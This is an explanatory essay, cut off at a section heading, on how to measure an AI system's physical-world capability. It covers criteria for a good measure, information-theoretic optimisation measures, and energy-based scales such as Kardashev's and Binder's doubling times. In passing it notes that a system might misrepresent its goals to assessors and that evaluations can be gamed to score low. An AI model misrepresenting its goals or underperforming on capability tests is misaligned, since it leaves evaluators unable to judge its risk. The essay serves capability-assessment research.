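# How to measure what an AI system can do in the physical world, and what a good measure should satisfy

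## The question and the four criteria

Physical-world capability is what an AI system could bring about in the physical world if it tried. A robot arm that can lift a crate has a little of it, and a system that could design, build and run its own factory would have much more. Measuring this capability means putting a number on it, so that an assessor can compare different systems or successive versions of one. Engineers have good measures for narrower things, such as the payload of an arm or the share of exam questions a language model gets right, but there is no accepted measure of the broad capability.

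Candidate measures come from several fields. Some count resources, chiefly energy and money. Others use information theory, the mathematics of messages and uncertainty, to measure how improbable an outcome was before the system acted, or how many different futures its actions can select between. Others add up the goals a system could attain, whatever its own goals are. More practical measures count how many physical tasks a system completes from a set it is given. Choosing between them requires deciding what a good measure should do, and a short forum post from 2022 is a useful place to start.

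### Three routes into the world

On 14 June 2022 DragonGod, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, a forum long interested in AI risk, asked how one might quantify an AI system's ability to influence the real world. He split the problem by the means the system uses. It can work through humans, by persuading, bargaining with or deceiving them. It can work through human infrastructure, which he defined broadly to include markets, courts, computer networks and every job in the economy. Or it can act on matter directly, without going through either. DragonGod called this last option the physics interface; a plainer name is the direct physical route. The means determines the category, whatever the target. A lethal autonomous weapon that shoots a person takes the direct physical route even though its target is human, and breaking into a web server counts as working through infrastructure even though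 a server is a physical object.

He sketched a measure of influence through humans called the "likelihood of successful persuasion", the chance that the AI could convince an arbitrary human to perform an arbitrary act. Because a raw probability counts all people and all acts equally, he suggested giving more weight to persuading powerful people and to persuading anyone to do something consequential. The score should be lower the longer the persuasion takes and the more willing the person already was. He proposed measuring influence through infrastructure by economic power, which might mean the present value of all the economic resources available to the system, or the highest rate at which it could use them. He left the details to economists, who have worked on the problem for centuries, and to markets, which already price much of what a civilisation does.

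For the direct physical route, he had a list of relevant skills (tool use, scientific research, engineering, invention) but no unit of measurement. So he asked for "money but for physics", a currency that could buy any physical capability. The analogy is appealing because a large fortune buys more than a small one, prices range from a cup of coffee to an aircraft carrier, and a dollar is worth the same to a charity as to an arms dealer.

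One reason to measure the direct physical route separately, even though any real system would mix all three routes, comes from *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. It argues that power in human affairs comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to collaborate, and that the skills AI developers now train for, such as coding, do not correlate strongly with it. The post gives the example of physicists, who do not run the world. If that is right, a single influence score would blend abilities that have little to do with each other, and a system with excellent laboratory technique but no political skill would get a middling score. The argument relies on human examples, and AI systems may combine the two sorts of skill more readily than people do, but an assessor could only notice that by scoring them separately.

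DragonGod wrote that he had a few candidate answers but was holding them back to avoid steering other people's thinking. He said he might post them in three days or whenever he finished a longer essay, but they do not seem to have appeared. In *DragonGod's Shortform*, his running page of notes on LessWrong, he describes a planned sequence of twelve posts. He had written about 8,700 words of it, which he guessed was 5% of the whole.

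DragonGod's later note, *Preliminary Thoughts on Quantifying Optimisation*, comes closest to an answer. It treats an optimisation process, roughly anything that moves the world towards states that rank higher on some scale, as doing "work", and it measures that work in units of information. According to the note, however, the amount of work is undefined until someone specifies the set of possible states, their probabilities and the objectives. DragonGod says he does not conceive of a general measure independent of those choices, so the proposal falls short of a universal currency. The note is about optimisation rather than capability, so it does not strictly withdraw the 2022 question, but it suggests that he had come to expect less.

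### Capability, propensity and impact

Suppose a robot arm has spent five years stacking boxes in a warehouse. Its impact so far is the boxes it has stacked. Its propensity is what it would do if left alone with a tray of watch parts, which may well be nothing. Its capability to make a watch is whether a working watch would result if the arm's controller tried to make one.

Capability, propensity and past impact can differ by any amount, and DragonGod's question is about capability. A record of past impact understates what an undeployed system can do. Propensity matters greatly for safety, but a new instruction or further training can change it quickly without changing the arm's motors or the controller's skill.

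The difficult part of the definition is "if it tried". A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a post that reviews ways to measure how strongly a process pushes the world towards preferred states, remarks that the concept of trying mostly breaks down when examined closely, and that defining it precisely takes a good deal of extra machinery. For AI models the machinery is practical, because evaluators have to find the instructions, tools and training that draw out a system's best effort. If they do this badly, the measured score drops although the capability hasn't changed, so in this sense every capability score is a lower bound.

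Capability also differs from efficiency. *Bits per Joule*, which summarises a framework for relating intelligence to thermodynamics, is partly about how much a system can influence its environment per unit of energy. A small, efficient device can score higher on that ratio than a large one and still be able to do far less. A claim about capability also needs a deadline, because a modest digging machine that repairs itself might level a mountain range given a million years.

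### Outcome, baseline, utility function, bit

Most of the mathematical proposals share a small vocabulary, which mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Optimisation Measures*, set out compactly.

An outcome is one way the world could turn out, described in as much detail as the assessor cares about. "The forest burns" and "the forest stands" make a set of two outcomes. If each outcome instead specifies exactly which trees burn, the set is enormous. Some measures give very different scores depending on which description the assessor picks.

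The baseline is the set of probabilities those outcomes would have if the agent did nothing, or took some default action. In a dry summer with a lot of lightning, a forest might have a one in fifty chance of burning anyway, and an arsonist's effect is the change from that probability. Baselines are hard to specify. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that a taco is easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert, and argues that finding the correct default probabilities is more or less the entire problem, since anyone who knows them already knows what makes one task harder than another. A comment under *Optimisation Measures* raises a different difficulty. Building a baseline requires removing the agent from one's picture of the world while keeping the rest fixed, so one must already be able to distinguish the agent from everything else.

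A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. A ranking is sometimes enough, but not when the agent has to choose between gambles. In an example from the same discussion, five outcomes are ranked from A, the worst, to E, the best, and the agent chooses between a 30% chance of B with a 70% chance of D, and a 40% chance of A with a 60% chance of E. If the outcomes have utilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the gambles tie at an average of 2.4. If E has a utility of 5 instead, the second gamble has the higher average, 3. The zero and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Multiplying every utility by the same positive constant, or adding the same constant to all of them, doesn't change the agent's choices. If a measure's score changes when the utilities are rescaled this way, the change reflects only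 the choice of scale.

A bit is the unit of information. One bit distinguishes two equally likely possibilities, and n bits distinguish 2 to the power n. Bits also measure surprise. An event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so an event with a one in eight chance carries three. The research group Dovetail uses this to define a bit of optimisation, which measures a change in a system's state by how surprising it is. An agent that secures the second best of eight equally likely outcomes has landed in the top quarter, which counts as two bits. Many researchers in this area hope that bits can measure "making things happen" as well as they measure communication. In the 1940s, Claude Shannon turned a vague notion of information into a quantity that means the same thing for a telegraph and a photograph.

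### What a measure has to satisfy

In his forum question, DragonGod loosely described four properties that a good answer should have. Each needs a more precise definition before a measure can clearly fail it.

The first criterion is agreement with common sense. The measure should match the everyday notion of real-world capability, and it should not score as negligible any action that strikes people as quite impactful. The second requirement is more precise. To test it, one can list acts whose importance nobody disputes, score them alongside something as slight as lifting a ball, and reject the measure if any of them scores no higher than lifting the ball. This matters to someone assessing AI risk because the more serious mistake is to give a dangerous system a reassuringly low score. A measure that gave every act a high score would also satisfy the second requirement, so the looser first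 requirement is still needed to rule out scoring trivial acts as great.

That clause is hard to apply because we ordinarily judge a result both by how large it is and by how hard it was to get. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two buttons, one that brings about the best world you can conceive of and one that gives you a taco. A measure based only on how highly the outcome ranks assigns vastly more optimisation to pressing the first button, although the finger does the same thing in both cases. This is absurd as a measure of skill but seems roughly right as a measure of capability, because an agent with access to the first button can change everything, and the ease of pressing it makes that worse.

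The second criterion is robustness across scales. DragonGod asked that the measure work at both the low end, such as raising a 100 g ball by one metre, and the very high end, such as stellar engineering or filling the reachable universe with paperclips (a stock example, in writing on AI risk, of immense power serving a pointless goal). A measure can fail by having a floor, below which every act scores zero, a ceiling, above which every act scores the maximum, or a change of rules partway up, which leaves scores at the top and bottom on different scales. An assessor can test this by scoring a task from each end, checking that both scores are finite and in the right order, and then checking that the measure still separates similar tasks at each end, such as raising a 100 g ball and raising a 1 kg one. This matters to assessors because they want to follow a line of systems as it improves, and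 a measure with a ceiling stops distinguishing between systems when they become most important to watch.

The third criterion is goal independence. In DragonGod's words, the measure "shouldn't care what the motivations, goals, or values" of the system are, and it should not systematically raise or lower any system's score because of them. This suggests a test in which an assessor replaces a system's goals, leaves its body, knowledge and skill unchanged, and scores it again. If the score changes, the measure fails. A measure that ranks outcomes by the system's own preferences fails badly, as an example from the discussion of optimisation shows. A person who is happiest watching television at home achieves their favourite outcome every evening, so the measure gives them a very high score. Goal independence matters to a risk assessor because goals are hard to observe, a system might misrepresent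 them, and whoever controls the system may be able to replace them. A score that holds whatever the goals are is therefore more useful than one that becomes invalid when they change. An assessor may still test a system against a fixed list of goals, provided the list is the same for every system and does not depend on any system's own goals.

The last criterion, generality, is that the measure should cover the many ways an agent can act directly on the physical world. It differs from scale in that it concerns the kind of act rather than its size. A measure built around pushing and lifting may work for anything from a grain of sand to a planet and still not apply to brewing a chemical, breeding a bacterium or focusing a beam of light. To test for generality, an assessor can name any direct way of changing matter and check whether the measure gives it a meaningful score without a special rule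 added for that case. If the measure leaves out some kinds of action, an AI system could become more dangerous in those ways without the assessor noticing.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), which proposes an index of AI capability, also makes generality one of its four axioms. It sorts test batteries into families, such as reasoning, memory and tool use, and gives an agent a separate score for each family, equal to its performance on the battery where it does worst. Taking the worst case is prudent when deciding whether to rely on a system, but it is the wrong choice for assessing harm, because a system that fails at nine kinds of physical action and excels at the tenth would get a low score despite the harm it could do with the tenth.

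### Four test cases

Criteria in the abstract are easy to agree with. Four concrete acts make it easier to see where a measure breaks.

DragonGod's low end is lifting a 100 g ball by one metre, which takes about one joule and which a toddler can do. A measure that cannot distinguish lifting the ball from leaving it on the ground has too high a minimum to capture most of what present robots do. The common-sense test also uses this lift as its reference for a trivial task.

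Assembling a mechanical watch takes less energy than lifting the ball. A simple watch has more than a hundred parts, and raising them all by ten centimetres takes perhaps a fiftieth of a joule, with a little more for tightening screws and winding the spring. The task demands precision, because only a tiny fraction of the ways to put the parts together produce a watch that keeps time. The watch therefore tests whether a measure accounts for control when hardly any energy or mass is involved. It also tests the looser half of the common-sense criterion. Few people would call one more watch an impactful event, but nobody would say that a machine able to build one has no more physical capability than a machine able to lift a ball.

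The forest fire reverses the proportions. A burning match gives off one or two kilojoules. If a thousand hectares then burn, with twenty tonnes of dry fuel per hectare at about 18 megajoules per kilogram, the fire releases close to 4 × 10¹⁴ joules, more than a hundred billion times what the match supplied. The arsonist decides whether the forest burns but has very little control over what happens after that, such as which trees survive, where the front stops or what shape the ash makes. A measure that rewards only fine control would tend to score this as a small act, which the common-sense criterion forbids. A measure that credits the agent with all the energy released has a different problem, because the forest had already stored that energy and the match only released it.

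Taking a star apart for material is the test case for the high end. Pulling the Sun's matter out of its own gravity would take several times 10⁴¹ joules, as much as the Sun emits as light over tens of millions of years, and collecting the material rather than just blowing the star up would also require control. There is some reason to take this case seriously, because people have done engineering calculations for the smaller task of taking planets apart. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* describes how Armstrong and Sandberg took a 1980s design for self-replicating space probes and a procedure for disassembling planets, and worked through the physics to argue that humanity could be ready to launch such probes within decades. Whether an AI could do anything like this is a separate question. *Where do you lie on two axes of world manipulability?* notes that people who disagree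 about superintelligence often disagree about both what physical law permits given unlimited time and resources and how easily a superintelligence could do it from a modest start. A measure doesn't have to settle either question, but it must be able to give a score for taking a star apart if some system did it.

### How the criteria pull apart

One deliberately crude measure is the mass of material that an agent can move or transform. If the Sun, with a mass of about 2 × 10³⁰ kg, scores 100 on a linear scale, the forest fire, which consumes about 20 million kilograms, scores about 10⁻²¹. The measure covers the full range of scales, but for practical purposes it gives both the forest fire and the ball a score of zero.

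The obvious fix is a logarithmic scale, on which every tenfold increase adds one point. With the ball at zero, the fire now scores about 8 and the star about 31, which looks much more reasonable. But burning a thousand hectares instead of one adds three points, the same as lifting 100 kg instead of 100 g, even though the difference in the fire matters far more. (Mass has worse faults than this one, such as scoring the finished watch no higher than the ball.) Robustness across scales therefore favours compression, which shrinks differences that are important by common sense. A sensible choice of scale reduces this conflict, but not the one between common sense and goal independence.

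Criteria that look harmless individually can be too demanding together, as happened with the six formal conditions that mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel proposed for measuring how much an action optimises a given utility function. Small changes in the inputs should make only small changes in the score. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive constant should not change the score, nor should adding a constant to them. The score should be zero when the action leaves expected utility (the probability-weighted average) the same as under the baseline, and of two actions, the one with the higher expected utility should always score higher. If an agent chooses randomly between two actions, its score should be the average of their scores, weighted by the probability of each action.

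They then proved that any measure meeting all six conditions is just expected utility, measured from the baseline in some chosen unit. One such measure divides the gain in expected utility by the difference in utility between two fixed reference outcomes. If the baseline gives an expected utility of 2, the action gives 5, and the reference outcomes differ by 10, the score is 0.3. This score contains no information that the utilities did not already contain, and they had a seventh condition, that the measure be "interesting and not weird". Because this condition is informal, the result is not a strict impossibility theorem, and they describe it as moderately strong evidence.

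Their solution, which they credit to Scott Garrabrant, drops the averaging condition. It starts from "disturbance", a goal-neutral quantity that records how far an action shifts the probabilities away from the baseline, and credits the agent only with the smallest disturbance that would have achieved a result at least as good. Any disturbance beyond that counts as wasted. Disturbance alone would pass the swap test, but separating achievement from wasted disturbance requires a utility function, which makes the measure depend on goals again.

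DragonGod's four criteria are too imprecise for anyone to prove a theorem of this kind about them. But the example does suggest that a measure that appears to satisfy all four is worth checking again, in case it satisfies one of them in name only.

### Practical demands

The first practical requirement is that an evaluator can compute the measure within a budget and a deadline. A measure could meet all four criteria and still be useless because it fails this one. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) lists properties to weigh when designing any metric, including cost, availability of the data, speed of feedback, simplicity, fairness and resistance to corruption, and warns that many of them are in tension. He also warns against the usual response of measuring whatever is easy. Counting the lines of code a programmer writes is simpler than judging how well the code performs. Similarly,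 an evaluator can more easily count the objects a robot picks up in an hour than find out what it could do in a week with a workshop.

People who compare unlike systems also want a score that doesn't depend on how a system is built, so that a neural network, a hand-written controller and a human with the same tools can all take the same test. The natural way to achieve this is to look only at results, but the commenter who gave the two-button example complains that the measure in question is "behaviorist" because it records which state of the world came about and ignores how the agent got there. With such a measure, an assessor cannot easily tell an able system from one that happened to be next to the right button.

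Finally, a measure should be hard to game. Manheim starts from Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Developers who know which tasks make up a capability score can train a system to do well on them, or to do badly if a high score would bring regulation. He discusses secrecy, randomisation and choosing the metric after the fact as defences, but notes that secrecy undermines trust in the result. A report he cites on automated vehicles calls for measures that are valid, feasible, reliable and "non-manipulatable".

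One of his examples applies to scale as well as to cheating. In the general population, taller people tend to be better at basketball, but among the very tallest people, the best players are unlikely to be the tallest. A correlation that holds across the ordinary range weakens when we select for extreme values, even if nobody cheats. Similarly, a proxy that ranks today's robots correctly could become a poor measure of capability among much stronger systems, where there would be few earlier cases to check it against.

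## Energy and money as measures of what an agent can do

One way to estimate what an agent could do is to count its resources. Armies count an enemy's fuel and shells, and banks count a borrower's assets, without knowing exactly what the enemy or borrower plans to do. DragonGod asked for "money but for physics", a resource we could count to estimate an agent's ability to act on matter.

The case for counting resources is fairly strong. Nearly every goal takes energy and material, whether it is building a hospital or making paperclips, so an assessor can learn something about what an agent can do without knowing its goals. Resources can be added together, since two full batteries hold twice as much energy as one. Having more of a resource is rarely worse, because an agent that doesn't need the second battery can leave it unused. Engineers and accountants also already have tools for measuring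 resources.

### The measuring stick problem

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, asked what makes something a resource. He started from coherence theorems, which show, roughly, that an agent with inconsistent preferences will throw away something of value. Suppose someone pays a dollar to swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, another dollar to swap mushroom for anchovy, and a third to swap anchovy for pepperoni. They end up with the pizza they started with and three dollars less.

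The argument depends on the dollars, because without them one could say that the person enjoys swapping pizzas, just as one could say that a rock has the goal of being a rock and achieves it. Wentworth calls money a "measuring stick of utility" and gives it two properties. Money adds across decisions, so three one-dollar swaps cost three dollars, and more money is better, all else equal. Similarly, lengths measured with a ruler add along a straight line, and a larger reading means a greater distance.

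The measuring stick problem is how to recognise such a resource when nobody has labelled it. A solution might be a program that takes a simulation of a world with strange physics and lists the resources it contains. Wentworth wants a method that works from the physics alone, without first assuming that the world contains agents who want things. He also asks what the existence of such a resource would imply about the utility functions it measures. He left both questions open, though he told a commenter that his next post would argue for a solution based on the effects agents have at a distance.

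Some replies objected that money has diminishing returns. A second million dollars is usually worth less to a person than the first, so utility doesn't rise in proportion to money. Another commenter answered that it doesn't have to, as long as the agent can exchange the resource for things it cares about and having more never makes it worse off. The objection matters even less for measuring capability, which depends on what the agent could do with the money, not on how much it would enjoy the result.

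Rivals are a bigger problem. One commenter noticed that a resource helps an agent only if the agent controls it, and that the same resource in an enemy's hands makes the agent's prospects worse. An assessor therefore has to count resources under the agent's control, which requires saying what the agent is and what control means. (This is awkward for an AI system that runs on somebody else's computers and spends somebody else's money.)

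The objection that seems most damaging for AI concerns understanding. A commenter described a person who knows how to design things, build them, raise funds and work with others, and who is about to start a project with no money and no contacts. This person is very likely to succeed. The commenter asked whether they have "resources", and whether there is any real line between understanding, resources and outcomes. A newly trained AI model is in a similar position. It owns nothing, so counting its assets would give a score of zero just when an assessor most needs a useful one.

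A smaller objection is that a measure based on spending would mostly leave out tools, which matter for physical work. An agent spends money and burns fuel, but it can keep using the same screwdriver. Such a measure would therefore miss most of what is on a watchmaker's bench.

### Power as a scale for civilisations

Energy is the most promising answer to Wentworth's question. If an isolated system's laws have the usual mathematical form and stay the same over time, physicists can define a conserved energy for it, so a program could in principle compute energy even for a simulated world with strange physics. The energy in heat, light, motion and chemical bonds is all measured in joules and can be added together, which is a good start toward a general measure.

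Astronomers have used energy as a measure of capability for sixty years. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev sorted civilisations by power, meaning energy used per second, while estimating how strong a radio signal an alien civilisation could send. His Type I was close to the Earth of his day, at about 4 × 10¹² watts. Type II uses the whole output of its star, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and Type III the output of a galaxy, about 4 × 10³⁷. Carl Sagan later proposed a continuous version, which in its modern form is

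K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10,

where P is the power in watts. A civilisation with 10¹⁶ watts has K = 1, and every tenfold increase in power adds 0.1.

The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, or 6 × 10²⁰ joules. Spread over the 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds in a year, that is 1.9 × 10¹³ watts. The logarithm is 13.28, so humanity scores K = 0.73. Someone who raises a 100 g ball by one metre in one second delivers about one watt. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so K = −0.6. A negative score only means that the power is below a megawatt. Raising a 1 kg ball the same distance in the same time scores −0.5, so the scale can distinguish between small tasks, and it also works for powers up to that of a galaxy.

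The compression makes large differences in power look small. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) gives humanity a score of 0.67, and a score of 0.73 would mean about four times as much power.

The Kardashev scale can also give ratings that conflict with common sense. According to *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), all life on Earth scores K = 0.89. That is roughly forty times the power humanity uses today, so algae and trees together rank above humanity, even though people can cut the trees down. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) objects that a civilisation that wastes its energy gets the same rating as one that uses equal power for sophisticated computation.

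The Kardashev scale leaves out almost all of the growth in computing capacity since 1950. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026) compares ENIAC, the room-sized computer of the 1940s, with El Capitan, a recent supercomputer. Between 1950 and 2025, humanity's energy supply grew about sixfold, which raised its Kardashev rating, K, by 0.08. Over the same period, the energy needed for one elementary operation fell by more than twelve orders of magnitude. If humanity had spent all its power on computing, with machines like ENIAC in 1950 and like El Capitan in 2025, it could have done about thirty trillion times as much computing in 2025 as in 1950.

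Consumption is also poor evidence of what an agent could do. *Kardashev's Classification at 50+* (Ćirković, 2016) borrows a case it calls Introdus from a novel by Greg Egan. A civilisation has uploaded itself into tiny, extremely efficient computers. It could carry out large feats of engineering on astronomical objects but sees no reason to. It uses hardly any energy, so its K is tiny despite its enormous capability. If its members changed their minds and started building, K would rise sharply although they had learned nothing new. Measured consumption therefore fails the test that a system's score should stay the same when its goals are swapped. Using the power an agent could command if it tried would fix this, but an assessor can't read that off a meter.

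Ćirković nevertheless defends the scale because he thinks cases like Introdus are rare and a single number is enough for organising a search for other civilisations. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) calls the Kardashev levels crude but without an obvious better replacement. Both defences are reasonable for astronomers, who can detect waste heat across a galaxy but little else. Someone assessing an AI system in a laboratory has much better evidence.

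### Energy that can do work, and the price of a bit

Using energy is not quite like spending money, because energy never disappears. Free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do work such as lifting or cutting, does run out. A bath holding 150 litres of water at 40 °C, in a room at 20 °C, gives off about 12.6 million joules as it cools. That would be enough to lift the ball almost thirteen million times, but the best possible engine could turn only about 0.4 million of those joules into work. Once the water reaches room temperature, it can do no work, although it still holds a lot of heat.

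Free energy is therefore the better measure, but it depends on the surroundings as well as on the object. The same bath could do more work next to a glacier, for example. An assessor has to specify an environment for the score to mean anything, much as the information-based measures need a baseline. Counting free energy instead of total energy has little effect on K. In a foreword to the Energy Institute review, the think tank Ember estimates that two-thirds of the world's energy supply ends up as waste heat, but leaving that part out only lowers humanity's K from 0.73 to 0.68.

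Putting things in order also requires a minimum amount of energy. A memory cell that is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1 has two possible states. Resetting it to 0 leaves only one, which lowers its entropy, a measure of how many states a system might be in. The second law of thermodynamics requires the entropy of the surroundings to rise by at least as much. Rolf Landauer showed that resetting one bit in this way releases at least kT ln 2 joules of heat, where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Gurses estimates that today's logic gates use about half a million times as much, counting the energy in the fuel used to generate their electricity.

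Order does require energy, but so little that the precision of a watch makes no noticeable difference to any energy total. Suppose a watch has 100 parts, and that fixing where each part goes takes six numbers, three for position and three for orientation. Specifying each number to one part in ten thousand takes about 13.3 bits, so the whole watch takes about 8,000. At Landauer's minimum, 8,000 bits require 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. Lifting the parts into place takes almost 10¹⁵ times as much.

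### The test cases in joules

The ball is simple. Its mass times the strength of gravity times the height is 0.1 × 9.81 × 1, or 0.98 joules.

For the forest, the fuel load and heat content assumed earlier give 3.6 × 10¹¹ joules for each burning hectare, or about 100 megawatt-hours.

The star's score comes from its gravitational binding energy, which is the energy needed to pull all its matter far apart. For a sphere of uniform density this is 3GM²/5R, where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass and R the radius. The Sun's mass of 2.0 × 10³⁰ kg and radius of 7.0 × 10⁸ m give about 2.3 × 10⁴¹ joules. The real Sun is much denser in the middle, which raises the figure, and its own heat supplies part of the energy, which lowers it. The estimate is therefore only precise enough to give a few times 10⁴¹ joules.

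| Test case | Energy the agent must supply (J) | Energy released (J) | Logarithm of the larger figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting the ball | 0.98 | none | 0 |
| Assembling the watch | about 0.02 | none | −1.7 |
| Setting 1,000 hectares alight | 1,000 to 2,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁴ | 14.6 |
| Taking the Sun apart | about 2.3 × 10⁴¹ | none | 41.4 |

Energy does very well on range. The scores cover 43 orders of magnitude without hitting a floor or a ceiling, and the star correctly scores highest. We can also use the scores to relate stellar engineering to a timescale. For example, a civilisation would need a K of about 2.5 to take the Sun apart in a thousand years.

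The watch, however, scores below the ball. Measuring the robot's electricity use instead doesn't help, because an arm that draws 200 watts for an hour uses 720,000 joules whether it assembles the watch correctly, assembles it wrongly or just moves through the air. The fire scores too high, because anyone with a match can release as much energy as a large power station produces in several days. A common-sense measure should count starting a forest fire as a serious act, but it shouldn't imply that the arsonist could have done anything else that takes 3.6 × 10¹⁴ joules.

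### Counting only the energy under control

Crediting an agent only with the energy it can direct would rank boiling a kettle above starting a forest fire, which violates the common-sense criterion. The arsonist controls only the match, so the fire would score one or two thousand joules. Bringing a litre of water from 20 °C to the boil takes about 335,000 joules, all of it under the cook's control, so the kettle would score more than a hundred times higher. A vial of live pathogen would score even lower than the fire, since it contains almost no energy and can multiply by feeding on its victims.

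Control is also a matter of degree. An engineer at a hydroelectric dam releases energy that rain and gravity stored, just as the arsonist releases energy that trees stored. We credit the engineer with the dam's output because the engineer can turn it up or down and send it to a smelter or a city. Someone who could only blow up the dam would release the same energy with one possible result. The two differ in how many things they could make the energy do, which joules don't measure.

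One commenter on Wentworth's problem described the resources under an agent's control as whatever turns the agent's small actions into large effects far away. A dollar, a computer and an online shop together are a powerful resource because a few finger movements can send any of millions of objects across the world. The match also greatly amplifies a small action, but it can produce only one kind of effect. The commenter said they had no idea how to use this definition to identify resources in an unfamiliar universe.

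### Adding a scale of fineness

If energy leaves out precision, a second number could measure it. The astrophysicist John Barrow proposed a scale that ranks civilisations by the smallest things they can manipulate. As Ćirković quotes it, a Type I-minus civilisation works on objects the size of its members, by building, mining, joining and breaking solids. Type II-minus works on genes, III-minus on molecules, IV-minus on single atoms, V-minus on atomic nuclei and VI-minus on elementary particles. The last type, Ω-minus, can manipulate the structure of space and time.

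Barrow's scale covers skills that a power rating leaves out, such as genetic engineering, but it doesn't separate the watch from the ball. Putting gears together is joining solids, so both belong at I-minus. The watch is hard to make because a hundred pieces have to be arranged correctly, and the scale measures only how small the pieces are.

It is also hard to say when someone has reached a level. Barrow thought humanity had only just entered the domain of atoms, and he put elementary particles beyond its reach. Gurses counts a level as reached as soon as anyone sets one of its objects to a chosen state. By that rule, humanity reached the atomic level in 1990, when two physicists positioned single atoms, and has since reached the level of elementary particles by setting the spins of electrons. Both judgements are defensible, because an experiment on one particle shows that something is possible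 but falls far short of being able to make things that way.

Gurses tries to combine the two scales by counting control operations. A control operation sets a feature of matter that has two possible values to one chosen in advance, whatever its state was before. An agent with power P that spends ε joules on each operation can perform P/ε of them per second. The combined index is K + B, where the efficiency term B is 0.1 × log(2.6 × 10⁻²³ J / ε). The reference value of 2.6 × 10⁻²³ J is Landauer's minimum at the temperature of deep space. Humanity's K is 0.73, and B is −0.78 for present-day logic gates, so humanity's combined score for computing is −0.05.

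This is a better way to compare technologies. Gurses can put the builders of the Great Pyramid, who used 2.8 × 10⁸ joules per block placed, on the same chart as the human body, which uses about 10⁻¹⁸ joules for each bit it specifies when it makes a protein. Surprisingly, the minimum energy per bit for any operation that resets something random is the same at every one of Barrow's levels, so working at smaller scales does not by itself lower the limit.

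But the index can't score the test cases properly. Gurses excludes combustion, because a fire doesn't set matter to specified values, and also excludes moving an object from one known place to another. This rules out the forest fire and the ball, as well as the watch if its parts start out neatly arranged in a tray. If the parts start out jumbled, assembling them counts as perhaps 8,000 operations on the assumptions above, the same as saving a one-kilobyte file. Gurses acknowledges that this is because the index counts how many bits an agent has set, regardless of their purpose, so a working machine scores no higher than junk of equal complexity. Measures of optimisation power, which are in bits from the start and are based on how improbable an outcome was, have the same problem.

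### How fast a machine economy could double its energy supply

A different approach is to measure how quickly an agent could double its energy, regardless of how much it has now. This answers the objection about understanding, at least in principle. A person or machine that knows how to build power stations will have a short doubling time even when starting with nothing, while someone who inherited a power station without knowing how it works will not.

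Damon Binder, a physicist who studies risks from AI at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, has estimated the shortest doubling time that known physics would allow on Earth. His analysis, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power*, rests on the energy payback time, which is how long a power source takes to produce the energy used to make it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. Even if nothing else limited growth, the number of such panels could grow by at most a tenth per day, so doubling would take about a week.

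Binder then designs a solar power system to reproduce as fast as possible. Ordinary panels need a lot of material to survive outdoors for decades. His panels are thin plastic film, like the sheeting farmers lay over soil, with a light-absorbing layer about a micrometre thick, and they only have to last a year. Built with today's industrial processes, the whole system, including iron-air batteries for the night and 1,000 km of transmission lines, would generate the energy used to build it in about ten days. If making the materials took only the thermodynamic minimum of energy, this would take about three days.

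Building factories takes energy too, and in a fast-growing economy there is little time to spread that energy over their output. An aluminium smelting cell, for example, has to run for sixteen days before the energy embodied in its output equals the energy that went into building it. Once factories and supply-chain delays are included, the doubling time for this design is about sixteen days. Across all the designs Binder considers, it stays between about ten days and a month, even if each link in the supply chain adds twelve days of transport. *The Industrial Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, likewise suggests that the amount of physical labour could eventually double in days or weeks.

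One advantage of doubling time over a count of joules is that it partly reflects skill at delicate work like a watchmaker's. To double its energy supply, a machine economy has to mine, smelt, refine, assemble, transport and install, and some of that work is delicate. Binder's grid takes 36 processes, including making silicon power electronics. A system that could lift parts but not assemble them couldn't double its energy supply.

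The Sun's total output is about forty-four doublings above humanity's current energy supply. Doubling every sixteen days would reach that output in less than two years, which is a good reason to extrapolate carefully. Binder's design only works on Earth, where covering all the land would yield about 6 petawatts after eight or nine doublings. It would run short of known reserves of iodine and caesium much earlier, at around 100 terawatts.

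Energy may not be what limits growth. In Binder's model of a fully automated economy using existing production methods, making energy free raises the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year. He thinks chips, robots and vehicles could be tighter constraints because they need long supply chains, and says they are harder to reason about from first principles. The headline result of his series is that the whole economy doubles roughly every year, according to the summary of Moorhouse's (2026) interview with him.

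The person who shared that interview on the Effective Altruism Forum comments that Binder's work shows such growth is possible but gives very little evidence about whether it is likely. That is a fair criticism of a forecast, but it matters less here because capability concerns what could happen if a system tried. A more serious limitation is that Binder assumes the capability an assessor would want to measure. He takes for granted abundant robot labour directed by AI that can do human cognitive work, then calculates what physics would let it achieve. Epoch AI knows of no other public attempt to work out the engineering of a future technology under explicit assumptions about AI, and would like others to vary those assumptions. Until somebody does, the estimate gives a limit on what any system could do on Earth with known methods, and assessors can't use it to distinguish between two actual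 systems.

Present robots would all have the same infinite doubling time, because none of them can reproduce its own power supply. A machine that is very good at destruction but can't build anything would also get that score. An assessor could use doubling time to track the most capable future systems, but it doesn't separate systems below a high level of capability, and it doesn't account for the forest fire.

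### The price of getting the same result elsewhere

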